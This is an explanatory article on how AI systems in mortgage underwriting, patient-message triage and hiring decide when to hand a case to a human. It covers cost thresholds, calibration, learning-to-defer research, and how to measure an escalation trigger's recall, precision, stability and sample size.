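# Testing whether AI systems in lending, triage and hiring hand the right cases to humans

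## What escalation to a human means in a decision system

Lenders, hospitals and employers now use AI systems to sort cases, such as who gets a loan, which patient needs attention first and which applicants get an interview. Vendors and deployers of these systems often promise that difficult cases will still go to a person. Keeping that promise depends on escalation, in which the system passes a case to a human for decision instead of acting on its own output. A deployer can test before launch whether the system escalates the right cases, but only after defining what counts as escalation and what counts as an error.

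Mortgage software was escalating cases to humans long before language models. When someone applies for a mortgage that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency, would insure, the lender's software may return "Refer". An underwriter, a specialist who judges whether a loan is sound, then has to review the file. In a clinic, a patient might write through the hospital's website that the skin around a week-old wound feels hot, and the software would pass the message to a nurse instead of replying with standard advice. A hiring tool might find a foreign diploma that matches nothing on its list of required qualifications and hold the application for a recruiter instead of rejecting it.

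### Two things called escalation in triage

In medicine, escalation has a second meaning. To escalate a patient's care is to advise something more urgent, such as a same-day appointment instead of home treatment. This differs from handing the decision to a human, and software can do either one without the other. If the program rates the wound message as urgent and automatically tells the patient to go to a walk-in clinic, the patient gets more urgent care but no nurse sees the message. If it rates the message as minor with low confidence, it may pass the message to a nurse, who corrects the rating. The program's rating was then an example of under-triage (advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs), but the handover worked. The dangerous case is a message wrongly rated as minor with high confidence, because no nurse reviews it.

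*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that clinics want software to route portal messages because the messages are short, informal and full of errors, and a busy practice cannot read each one in time. The paper contrasts its own task, routing each message along several dimensions, with a benchmark that only asks which of two messages is more urgent. A program could get every comparison right without determining who should handle each message, because ranking messages by urgency does not set a cut-off.

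The two meanings overlap in practice. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) sketches a workflow in which any message that a model labels urgent or an emergency goes to a human, even if the models agree. Messages that are ambiguous, that the models disagree on, or that produce invalid outputs also go to a human. Only messages that the models agree are low-risk, such as those labeled self-care, might one day skip review, and they would still be audited. Because the urgency label triggers review in this design, testing how well models judge urgency also reveals something about the handover. For example, a message that every model wrongly labels self-care may reach nobody. But that test doesn't show whether disagreement and ambiguity identify the messages that the models get wrong. Even the best configurations tested misclassified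 a substantial fraction of messages, and the paper advises against letting any of the models work alone.

### What sets an escalation off

An escalation trigger is whatever sends a case to a human. It can be a rule that people wrote in advance, a threshold on a score, or the model's own judgement that it should not act alone. Mortgage software has long used rules and scores for this.

The FHA's scorecard is a statistical formula that takes in a borrower's credit history and application data. It returns either "Accept" or "Refer", according to the *TOTAL Scorecard* page from HUD, the FHA's parent department. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, though lenders must downgrade certain cases by hand. "Refer" means that an FHA-approved underwriter must underwrite the loan. Lenders may not accept or deny a loan based on the scorecard's assessment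 alone.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, run their own software with similar outcomes, but what follows a referral differs. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019), a lender that receives "Refer with Caution" should first check that the data were accurate and look for relevant facts that the software never received. It can then correct the file and resubmit it. If the result is the same, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand if the loan type allows it. The *Selling Guide* still included "Refer with Caution" in August 2026. Freddie Mac is stricter. For a loan marked "Caution", its *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor® Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) require manual underwriting and forbid the reviewer to judge the borrower's capacity to repay acceptable because of information the software has already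 evaluated. The reviewer may count verified income that was missing from the submission, as well as the energy savings of an efficient house.

That restriction gives the human a task other than repeating the calculation. For example, if a borrower has a past foreclosure, the reviewer has to establish whether it came from financial mismanagement or from circumstances beyond the borrower's control, as shown by a statement from the borrower and documents from third parties. Freddie Mac generally asks for 84 months of restored credit if the cause was mismanagement and 36 if it was beyond the borrower's control.

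However, these referrals do not quite match the promise that difficult cases go to a person. The software refers a loan because the predicted risk is high, not because the prediction is uncertain. Freddie Mac describes a Caution as a strong indication that the layers of risk are excessive and that the loan is unlikely to meet its requirements. Freddie Mac's *Run with Opportunity*, a more encouraging page for lenders, says that a Caution "is not rejection" but a redirection. A loan that scores just inside the acceptable range may be the hardest to judge, yet it normally goes through without manual review. The underwriter therefore receives the cases that the software would not approve, and a deployer who expects the doubtful ones should check whether a vendor's threshold refers uncertain cases or high-risk ones.

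Fixed rules fail differently, because they cover only the cases they specify, though anyone can check whether a rule applied. In a 2013 letter, HUD listed reasons for manually downgrading an Accept to a Refer, such as inaccurate credit reports, and added a new rule covering every loan where the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debt payments took more than 43% of income. That rule applied to a borrower with a score of 619 and a ratio of 44%, but not to one with a score of 625 and a ratio of 55%, whose loan would have been downgraded only for some other reason.

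An organization can also remove an escalation rule, as the FHA did with this one in August 2016. FHA (2019) wrote that the removal had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured, and the agency changed its scorecard so that some risky combinations would again go to manual underwriting. By the first quarter of fiscal year 2019, more than 13% of newly insured mortgages had credit scores below 620, nearly a fifth higher than the previous year's share. It is hard to say how much of this increase the removal caused, because the notice has no comparison that would isolate the rule's effect and cash-out refinancing was growing sharply over the same period.

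### When the model itself chooses

With a large language model, a deployer can skip the rule and the score and let the model choose whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, tested eight models this way on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals. A typical loan case describes an applicant who wants $12,000 to consolidate debts and has five years of employment, debts at 14.3% of income and a credit score of 712. The model first predicts whether the lender approved the loan. It is then shown its prediction and must either implement it or escalate.

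Whether a model escalates a case depends partly on its estimate of its own accuracy. To control that estimate, the researchers attached a statistic to each case, for instance that 91% of applicants with scores above 700 had been approved. They varied the figure to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases. A model with a higher threshold escalates more readily. (The paper's introduction reverses this relationship, but its results section is correct.) GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it decided half of its cases itself even when its expected accuracy was only slightly better than chance. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%. The fitted thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were over 100%, so the fit predicts that they would escalate more than half of their cases even at perfect accuracy.

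This kind of trigger is risky because nobody wrote it down. A deployer can read a fixed rule or adjust a threshold, but has to measure how readily a model escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could not predict this from a model's size or architecture. Several models were also erratic, at some points escalating more often as the stated accuracy rose. The eight models were mostly small or older and the exact figures will become outdated, but a deployer whose vendor swaps one model for another has good reason to measure again.

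Score thresholds and model choices both depend on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred loans, about ninety of those answers should be correct. If only seventy-five are, a rule that escalates everything below 85% lets all hundred through, including the twenty-five errors. A system can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular groups of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's confidence from how often it escalated when it had no statistic to go on. Its average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its confidence was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications, which would have meant needless referrals for a lender, and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments, which would have meant confident mistakes for a website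 moderating comments.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A system that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help choose which cases to pass to a human.

### Four outcomes, and who decides which is which

Whatever the trigger, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | The system decides alone | The system passes the case to a human |
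|---|---|---|
| **The system could handle the case** | Rightly automated | Over-escalated: an underwriter spends an hour on a routine loan |
| **The case should go to a human** | Under-escalated: a confident "minor" goes out to a patient with an infected wound | Rightly escalated |

Vendors often quote coverage, the share of cases that the system decides without a human, which is the sum of the two cells in the table's left-hand column. Coverage doesn't measure whether those decisions are correct, so a tool with 90% coverage may be saving staff a great deal of routine work or hiding a great many mistakes. A deployer can't eliminate both under-escalation and over-escalation by moving a threshold, because a stricter threshold usually reduces the first and increases the second. Where to set it depends on the harm a mistake does compared with the burden of a review.

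To place each case in the right row of the table, a tester needs a reference label, which is the answer the test scores the system against. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the label for each loan case is a lender's past decision. A model that matches it has reproduced the lender's judgement, which may have been poor. The label does not show whether the applicant would have repaid or whether a human should handle the case. The researchers had to derive the latter from the accuracy attached to the case and an assumed penalty for errors.

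In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) included "refer" as a correct label, alongside "accept" and "reject". They generated 635 fictional applications for small-business insurance and a 143-page rulebook, and people checked the correct label for each application. The label was "refer" for 163 of them, so a system that agreed with every label would decide about 74% of the applications itself (its coverage). In a fifth of the applications, the fact that would settle the decision was not in any document. For example, a grocery and café is insurable only if the grocery part is under 5,000 square feet, but no document gives its size. The correct answer is to refer, even though a guess might turn out right.

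Guessing complicates this sort of scoring. Another fifth of the applications omitted a fact that a system could find only in outside data. The simplest system in the comparison had no access to outside data, but still matched the label on 80.3% of them. Some of those matches were probably lucky guesses, which were easier to make because most applications in the whole set deserved rejection. Scoring by the label counts a lucky match as rightly automated, though an underwriter who saw how the system reached it would call it under-escalated. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether "should go to a human" means that the system was wrong or that it had no sound basis for deciding.

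### Why accuracy does not describe the behaviour

Richardson and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in three arrangements. The first put everything into a single prompt, the second added passages retrieved from the rulebook, and the third split the work into steps, including one that looked for missing facts and sent the case to a human if they stayed missing. On the 127 applications that nobody could decide from the evidence, the single prompt correctly referred 56.7%, the version with retrieval 53.5% and the stepwise version 84.3%. The single prompt therefore decided 55 applications it should have referred, and the stepwise system decided 20. The gap in overall accuracy between these two was much smaller, at 77.6% against 86.5%. The stepwise system also accepted all of the applications that met every rule, so it was not referring everything.

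The size of the gain should be treated with some caution, because Richardson and colleagues designed both the types of case and the system with a step for each type, and real applications will be messier. The comparison does show that the same model can handle missing facts recklessly or carefully depending on the system around it. Part of that system was a simple rule that sent a case to a human by default when the software could not parse the model's output. The rule is sensible, but a referral caused by a garbled answer is no evidence that the model detected anything missing.

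Instructions can also improve a model's choices about when to escalate, though the effect varies by model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence to the prompt, saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating, measured against the policy that suits those costs, rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. Qwen3.5-9B's share rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy at the underlying task would not have revealed the earlier differences in how readily the models escalate. On average, all eight predicted the human decisions correctly between 75% and 80% of the time, but their implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to above 100%.

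Escalation depends on the model, instructions, threshold, queue and reviewer together, so a figure that a vendor measured on the model alone covers only the first of these. If the software flags a patient's message about a hot wound on Friday evening and the nurse does not open her list until Monday, a test that checks only the flag will count a correct escalation, even though the patient waited all weekend. What the nurse then does with the message, and whether she decides better than the software would have, must be tested separately.

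## When a system should escalate

A system should escalate a case when acting on its own answer would cost more, on average, than having a person decide. A threshold for escalation is easier to set when every cost is measured in units of one human review. A review then costs 1, and acting on a wrong decision costs R, the cost ratio. If a review costs a lender $100 and a wrong decision costs $400, R is 4.

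Let p be the probability that the system's decision is correct. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right. With probability 1 − p the decision is wrong and costs R, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × R. Escalating costs 1, assuming for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The system should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × R > 1

Dividing both sides by R gives 1 − p > 1/R, which rearranges to

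p < 1 − 1/R

When a mistake costs four times as much as a review (R = 4), the threshold is 75%. Acting on a loan decision that is 90% likely to be right costs 0.4 of a review on average, so the system should go ahead. At 60% it costs 1.6 reviews, so an underwriter should decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the system's estimate of p is accurate. The formula can also convert the thresholds they measured into costs. GPT-5-mini, with a threshold of 53%, escalated as if a mistake cost about two reviews, and GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, as if it cost about eleven.

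Real cost ratios may be much higher than 4. If a lender loses $6,000 on a bad loan that a $100 review would have stopped, R is 60 and the threshold is above 98%.

### Overconfidence

The rule depends on the true p, but the system has only an estimate. Suppose it is 70% likely to be right about a loan but estimates 80%. With R = 4, the estimate is above the threshold, so the system acts, with an expected loss equivalent to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews. Escalating would have used one review. Over 10,000 such loans, the difference adds up to 2,000 reviews.

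If the system overestimates its accuracy by 10 points on every case, it escalates only when its true accuracy is below 65% instead of 75%, so it wrongly keeps every case in between. If it underestimates by 10 points, the effective threshold rises to 85%, and the system passes on cases it should have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as a constant bias grows in either direction.

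Overconfidence becomes more harmful than underconfidence when a mistake is much worse than an extra review. If a mistake is as bad as 20 reviews (R = 20), the system should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. A system that is overconfident by 10 points can act on a case it has an 85% chance of getting right, for an expected loss equal to 3 reviews, when escalating would have taken 1. Underconfidence of the same size would make it escalate everything, which wastes at most one review per case.

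A constant bias is easy to correct once measured. If a system always overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, a deployer who wants a threshold of 75% can set it at 85% on the system's own scale. Uneven bias is harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) considers a classifier that overestimates its accuracy when it gives one answer and underestimates it when it gives another. A separate threshold for each answer can then select the right cases, while no single threshold can. The paper tests this on remote-sensing images of English farmland, with two classifiers sorting pixels into five types such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave better accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, the thresholds were chosen on the same pixels used for scoring, so five adjustable thresholds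 were almost certain to do at least as well as one. The paper's mathematical argument is more convincing than its experiment. Separate thresholds also wouldn't help a lender whose system is overconfident about self-employed applicants, because thresholds for "approve" and "refuse" do not separate those applicants from the rest.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewer is wrong on a share h of cases like this one, and that the reviewer's mistakes cost as much as the system's. Escalating costs one review plus h × R for the mistakes that follow, so the system should escalate when

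(1 − p) × R > 1 + h × R

which gives

p < 1 − 1/R − h

With R = 4 and h = 10%, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The system should now act on the loan with 70% accuracy, which it would have sent to a perfect reviewer. Sending the loan to this reviewer costs the equivalent of 1.4 reviews, compared with 1.2 for acting on it.

| Cost ratio (R) | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who errs on 10% of cases |
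|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 20 | 95% | 85% |
| 50 | 98% | 88% |

In a yes-or-no decision, a system should never escalate if the threshold is 50% or less, because the more likely answer always has at least an even chance of being right. With R = 4, the threshold falls to 50% when the reviewer errs on a quarter of cases. When mistakes are ruinous, the cost of a review hardly matters, but the reviewer's error rate still does. However large R becomes, a system that is right 92% of the time should not pass the case to someone who is right 90% of the time.

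The system that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points also has an effective threshold of 65%. With this reviewer, it would escalate the right cases by accident, but a tester who assumed a perfect reviewer would fault it for escalating too few.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Using a single R means treating all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. When a lender wrongly approves a loan, it or its insurer loses money, and the borrower may be left with a debt and a damaged credit record. When it wrongly refuses one, the applicant goes without the loan, and the lender loses some interest and usually never finds out that it made a mistake. In triage, advice that is not urgent enough mostly harms the patient, while advice that is too urgent takes up the clinic's time and delays other patients. An employer that wrongly advances an applicant wastes an interview, but an applicant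 it wrongly rejects may miss out on a job.

Setting separate costs for wrong approvals and wrong refusals gives two thresholds. Let q be the probability that an applicant would repay, and suppose that a wrong approval costs as much as 10 reviews and a wrong refusal as much as 4. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 10 reviews, which is less than one review when q is above 90%. Refusing has an expected cost of q × 4 reviews, which is less than one review when q is below 25%. Everyone in between should go to an underwriter. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) also uses two thresholds on a single score in one of its models, with a "pass" to the human for scores between them.

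Which cases a system should escalate depends heavily on whose losses the deployer counts. Suppose the lender counts only its own lost interest and sets the cost of a wrong refusal at 1.25 times the cost of a review. The system will now automatically refuse anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. That includes an applicant with a 75% chance, whose case would have gone to an underwriter at the earlier figure of 4. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the lower figure leaves out the applicant's loss.

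### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who later analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow worked on pattern recognition and let a classifier decline to answer, which is now called the reject option. "Reject" here means declining to classify a case, not turning down an applicant. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when the probability of its likeliest answer is below 1 minus the cost of a rejection, with the cost of an error set to 1. On that scale a rejection costs 1/R, so the threshold is 1 − 1/R, as derived above.

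Chow also pointed out in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from how often the classifier rejects cases at each threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 75% to 76% makes it reject another 2% of all cases. The classifier had roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong on each of those, so together they accounted for errors on about 0.5% of all cases. Adding up these amounts across thresholds gives the total error rate without anyone checking an answer. But this works only if the probabilities are right. If the system is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low.

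Low probability is only one reason to decline a case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A loan application is ambiguous if applicants with identical files sometimes repay and sometimes default. More training data will not help if the files lack the information that separates the two groups. An application is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, for example because it is the first from someone paid in a foreign currency. The system's estimate of p can be badly wrong on a novel case, so a system that escalates only when p falls below a threshold may decide the case itself. A separate filter that compares each case with the training data can catch novel cases, but it typically detects only novelty.

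In Chow's version, a rejection costs the same for every case. Madras and colleagues replaced that fixed cost with the reviewer's expected loss on each case, and called this learning to defer. They prove that the two methods coincide if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who is never wrong. Otherwise the two methods can differ sharply. Suppose software for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group of applicants, a less biased system should defer less often on that group.

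Madras and colleagues simulated the reviewers in their experiments because real decision data were hard to obtain. They made one reviewer highly biased, for example, and another unreliable on some subgroups. The combined decisions were more accurate or fairer when the system accounted for these patterns in choosing which cases to defer. But the simulation can't show whether real underwriters or nurses err in patterns stable enough for a system to use.

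Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, present a training method with a stronger guarantee. When only mistakes matter, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. They note that one can also add a penalty for using the expert's time. Their method adds "defer" to the possible answers, such as "approve" and "refuse", and trains the system on cases with known answers and the expert's recorded decisions. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the best rule.

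They also explain why it can be a mistake to train a model first and add deferral later. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can separate "yes" from "no" only with a straight line. A model trained on everyone will probably fit neither group, but one trained to account for the expert can fit the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert. A deployer that buys a finished model and puts a threshold on it is adding deferral later, though the disadvantage should shrink as models become more flexible.

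Later work gives the system more choices. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study systems that choose among several experts, each with a cost that varies by case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and what information to obtain for that expert. For a given expert, information is worth obtaining if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. A junior underwriter with the applicant's tax record might therefore be a better choice than a senior one without it.

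### What the human knows

Human reviewers often have information that the system lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) cites a nine-variable score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which physicians may consider when deciding whom to admit.

Pugnana and colleagues argue that choosing between the human and the system can waste information that only one of them has. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The system sees only the first, perhaps from vital signs, and the human sees only the second, perhaps from the patient's spoken history. Each can rule out two answers but must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, while a model that receives both facts is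 right every time.

The example is deliberately extreme because the human never sees the vital signs. A nurse who received both the readings and the patient's message could combine them herself. The value of an escalation therefore depends partly on what information the system passes on with the case.

The human's extra information also changes which cases the system should send. If staff can help with only a tenth of cases, Pugnana and colleagues show that the system should send the tenth where that information would reduce the expected loss most, which need not be the cases with the lowest confidence. Suppose a nurse's information would raise accuracy from 60% to 65% on one message and from 75% to 95% on another. A confidence threshold would send the first, even though the second gains four times as much. However, the system has to predict this gain without seeing the information, a difficulty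 Mozannar and Sontag also raise. For example, software that has no record of anticoagulants cannot identify the patients who take them.

### When reviewers have a queue

The derivation counted only the cost of one review for each escalation, however many cases were already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also count the delay that each new case causes. Their threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the full cost of one more escalation to the cost of an error, and it changes with the backlog and the time remaining.

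With R = 4 and no delay, the threshold is 75%. If the backlog means that escalating one more case adds waiting equivalent to half a review, the escalation imposes a burden equal to 1.5 reviews, and the threshold falls to 62.5%. If the system is 70% accurate on a message, it would send the message to a nurse on a quiet morning but answer it itself on a busy afternoon. When the queue is full, the system can't escalate anything more. A test with an empty queue would therefore not show how such a system behaves when the queue is long or full.

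Saketos and colleagues simulated a queue using medical exam questions and a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, but a large difference once cases piled up. They assume that reviewers are always right and that waiting does the same harm in every case. The second assumption suits exam questions better than patients, because a message about an infected wound can't wait as long as a request for a routine prescription.

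In their setting, the correct answer also becomes known only for escalated cases, and only after the review. Any deployer could face this problem. If the first few reviews happen to make the system look more reliable than it is at a certain confidence level, it may stop escalating those cases and never collect the evidence that would show the error. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm guards against this by assuming an accuracy at the low end of what the evidence allows, so it tends to escalate more while evidence is scarce.

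### What the theory cannot supply

None of these formulas can be used to work out how bad a mistake is. Raising R from 4 to 20 moves the threshold from 75% to 95%, and no dataset is enough to determine which value of R is right, partly because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume fixed, known costs. A deployer can at least repeat a test with several values of R and check whether the system passes every time.

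The true p of a single case isn't observable either. Each decision turns out right or wrong, so a probability can be checked only over a group of similar cases, and the result depends on which group is used. A system might decide correctly for 90% of applicants with a credit score near 712 but for only 70% of the self-employed applicants among them. Hendrickx and colleagues make the related point that a perfect rejector would have to know the true relationship between cases and answers, which is what the model was trained to learn.

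A system can escalate the right cases without estimating probabilities precisely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. With R = 4, acting on a case with 74% accuracy carries an expected loss equal to 1.04 reviews, compared with 1 for escalating it. Estimates that are far too high do the most harm, so a tester should look for those first.

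Finally, the formulas only work if the reviewer's error rate is constant. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed decision-maker, but escalation changes the reviewer's job. An underwriter who used to see every loan now sees mostly difficult ones, perhaps more of them per day, with the system's answer already on the screen. If that raises the error rate h from 10% to 20%, the threshold with R = 4 should drop from 65% to 55%. The system would then send fewer cases, which might let the underwriter slow down and make fewer mistakes, so the threshold would have to rise again. An error rate measured under the old workload is therefore a poor basis for setting the threshold.

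## How to measure whether escalation triggers work

A tester has to count both under-escalation and over-escalation. Suppose a lender tries its software on 10,000 loan applications. The software would decide 300 of them wrongly, so those need an underwriter, and the other 9,700 are routine. The trigger escalates 285 of the 300, along with 970 of the routine applications (a false-alarm rate of 10%).

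| | Escalated | Decided by the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs an underwriter** | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| **Routine** | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| **Total** | 1,255 | 8,745 | 10,000 |

These counts give four basic measures:

- Trigger recall = escalated cases that needed a human / all cases that needed a human = 285 / 300 = 95%
- Trigger precision = escalated cases that needed a human / all escalated cases = 285 / 1,255 = 23%
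- Escalation rate = escalated cases / all cases = 1,255 / 10,000 = 12.6%
- Error rate among automated cases = wrong automated decisions / all automated decisions = 15 / 8,745 = 0.17%

None of these measures is enough alone. A trigger that escalates everything has perfect recall, and one that escalates only a single obvious case has perfect precision. Overall accuracy is even less useful. This trigger routes 9,015 of the 10,000 applications correctly, or 90%, while a trigger that never escalated anything would route 97% correctly but miss all 300 that should go to a human.

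Precision also depends on the share of cases that need a human. If 1,500 of the 10,000 applications needed an underwriter, the same trigger would catch 1,425 of them and raise 850 false alarms, so its precision would be 63% instead of 23%. At 23%, underwriters review about 4.4 files for every error they prevent, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 4.4 reviews.

A deployer should also check which outcome a vendor counts as positive. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, counts trusting a correct prediction as a true positive. By that definition, the lender's trigger has a precision of 8,730 / 8,745, or 99.8%.

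### Error against coverage

An evaluator can plot error against coverage by ranking the applications by the software's confidence and moving the escalation threshold along the list. The third row below is the lender's trigger, and the other rows are invented settings of the same software.

| Escalated | Coverage | Wrong automated decisions | Error rate among automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 300 | 3.00% |
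| 500 | 95% | 120 | 1.26% |
| 1,255 | 87% | 15 | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 6 | 0.09% |

The first 500 escalations prevent 180 errors, or one for every 2.8 reviews. Increasing escalations from 1,255 to 3,000 prevents only nine more errors, or one for every 194 additional reviews. A buyer cannot see this tradeoff if the vendor quotes only one point on the curve.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the selective risk, which is the error rate among automated cases, from the generalized risk, which divides the same errors by all cases, including the escalated ones. For the lender's trigger the two are almost equal, at 0.17% and 0.15%. If the software decided only 2,000 applications and got 15 wrong, the selective risk would be 0.75% and the generalized risk would still be 0.15%. An applicant whose loan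 the software has decided faces the selective risk, while the lender can use the generalized risk to estimate how many mistakes to expect overall.

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that the usual version, which averages the selective risk, gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Among 100 cases, an error on the most confident one adds about seven times as much to the score as an error on the fiftieth most confident. Averaging the generalized risk instead lowers that ratio to about two, and doing so substantially changed the rankings of confidence measures on five of the six datasets tested. A deployer who will run the system at one threshold needs the error rate at that threshold more than either average.

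Tied scores can make the curve misleading. A language model might report 90% confidence on 4,000 applications, and a lender using a threshold can then escalate only all of them or none. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over random orderings of tied cases so that the score does not depend on their order in the file. But a lender could reach the coverage levels between escalating all and none only by picking among the tied applications at random.

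### Whether the same case gets the same routing

A language model may escalate an application to a human on Monday and decide an identical one itself on Tuesday. To measure this, a tester can submit each case twice and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose routing changes. The second submission can repeat the first exactly, reword the facts (for example, by replacing "employed for five years" with "in the same job for 60 months"), or reorder them (for example, by listing the debts before the income). Neither rewording nor reordering is a reason to route the application differently.

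Two triggers with the same recall can differ greatly in stability. If the lender's trigger misses the same 15 applications every time, the lender can study them, perhaps find that most come from seasonal workers, and write a rule to escalate such applications. If instead each of the 300 applications that should be escalated has a 5% chance of being missed on any run, a second run will miss a mostly different 15, and about 29 will be missed at least once in two runs. The lender then has no pattern to write a rule for. It could run the software twice and escalate an application if either run flags it. That would reduce the expected misses to fewer than one, but if the false alarms are equally random, they would rise from 970 to about 1,840.

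Testers can make reruns agree by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the goal is to study the model at that temperature. A model that escalates an application to an underwriter in 40% of runs may never escalate it at zero temperature.

An escalation trigger that flags the same cases on every rerun may flag different ones when its prompt is reworded. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) measured recall, workload and run-to-run consistency when language models selected studies for a literature review. It did not systematically vary the prompt, so its consistency figures apply to one set of instructions.

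### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a new version of the trigger misses none of the n relevant cases in a test, meaning the cases that need a human. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that clean result is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, for trials so small that a side effect may never show up. The approximation is good when n is above about 30. By that approximation, a tester needs about 300 relevant cases without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number, 299.

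Only 3% of the lender's applications need an underwriter, so the lender must draw about 10,000 at random to get 300 that do. The other 9,700 don't help measure recall. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take 100,000 applications. If a triage system were tested on only four emergency vignettes (written test cases) and caught all four, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 53%.

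A test that allows no misses also fails many good triggers. A trigger with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 relevant cases. The lender could allow one miss, but would then need about 475 relevant cases to support the same claim. The original trigger missed 15 of 300 cases, or 5%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

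*REducing Colonoscopies in patients without significant bowEl DiseasE*, the protocol for a study of stool and urine tests, calls for 200 people with significant bowel disease so that the researchers can measure a recall of 97% with a confidence interval 5 points wide. The researchers expected 19% of participants to have the disease, so they needed 1,053 participants. They expected only about 55% to return usable samples, so they planned to recruit 1,915. A lender should likewise sample extra files if it expects that its underwriters will be unable to agree on some of them.

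With a small sample, luck can also decide whether a product meets a target. In simulations of COVID-19 tests, *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity* found that about 39% of evaluations with 30 uninfected patients missed the target for correctly clearing them. With 160 patients, between 4% and 5% did. Improvement levelled off at around 250 patients, but that number is specific to the simulation's targets and would be too small for the lender's 1% bound.

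### Enriched test sets

Labelling 10,000 applications to find 300 relevant ones is expensive, so testers often build an enriched set with a larger share of difficult cases. Suppose the lender combines its 300 relevant applications with 300 routine ones chosen at random. The trigger catches 285 of the relevant applications and raises 30 false alarms. Its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged, but its precision now appears as 90% and its escalation rate as 52.5%.

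Reweighting corrects both figures. Each routine application in the set stands for about 32 in the full pool (9,700 / 300), so the 30 false alarms count as 970 and precision returns to 23%. But sampling error remains. Thirty false alarms in 300 are compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 7% and 14%, or about 680 to 1,360 needless reviews in the full pool.

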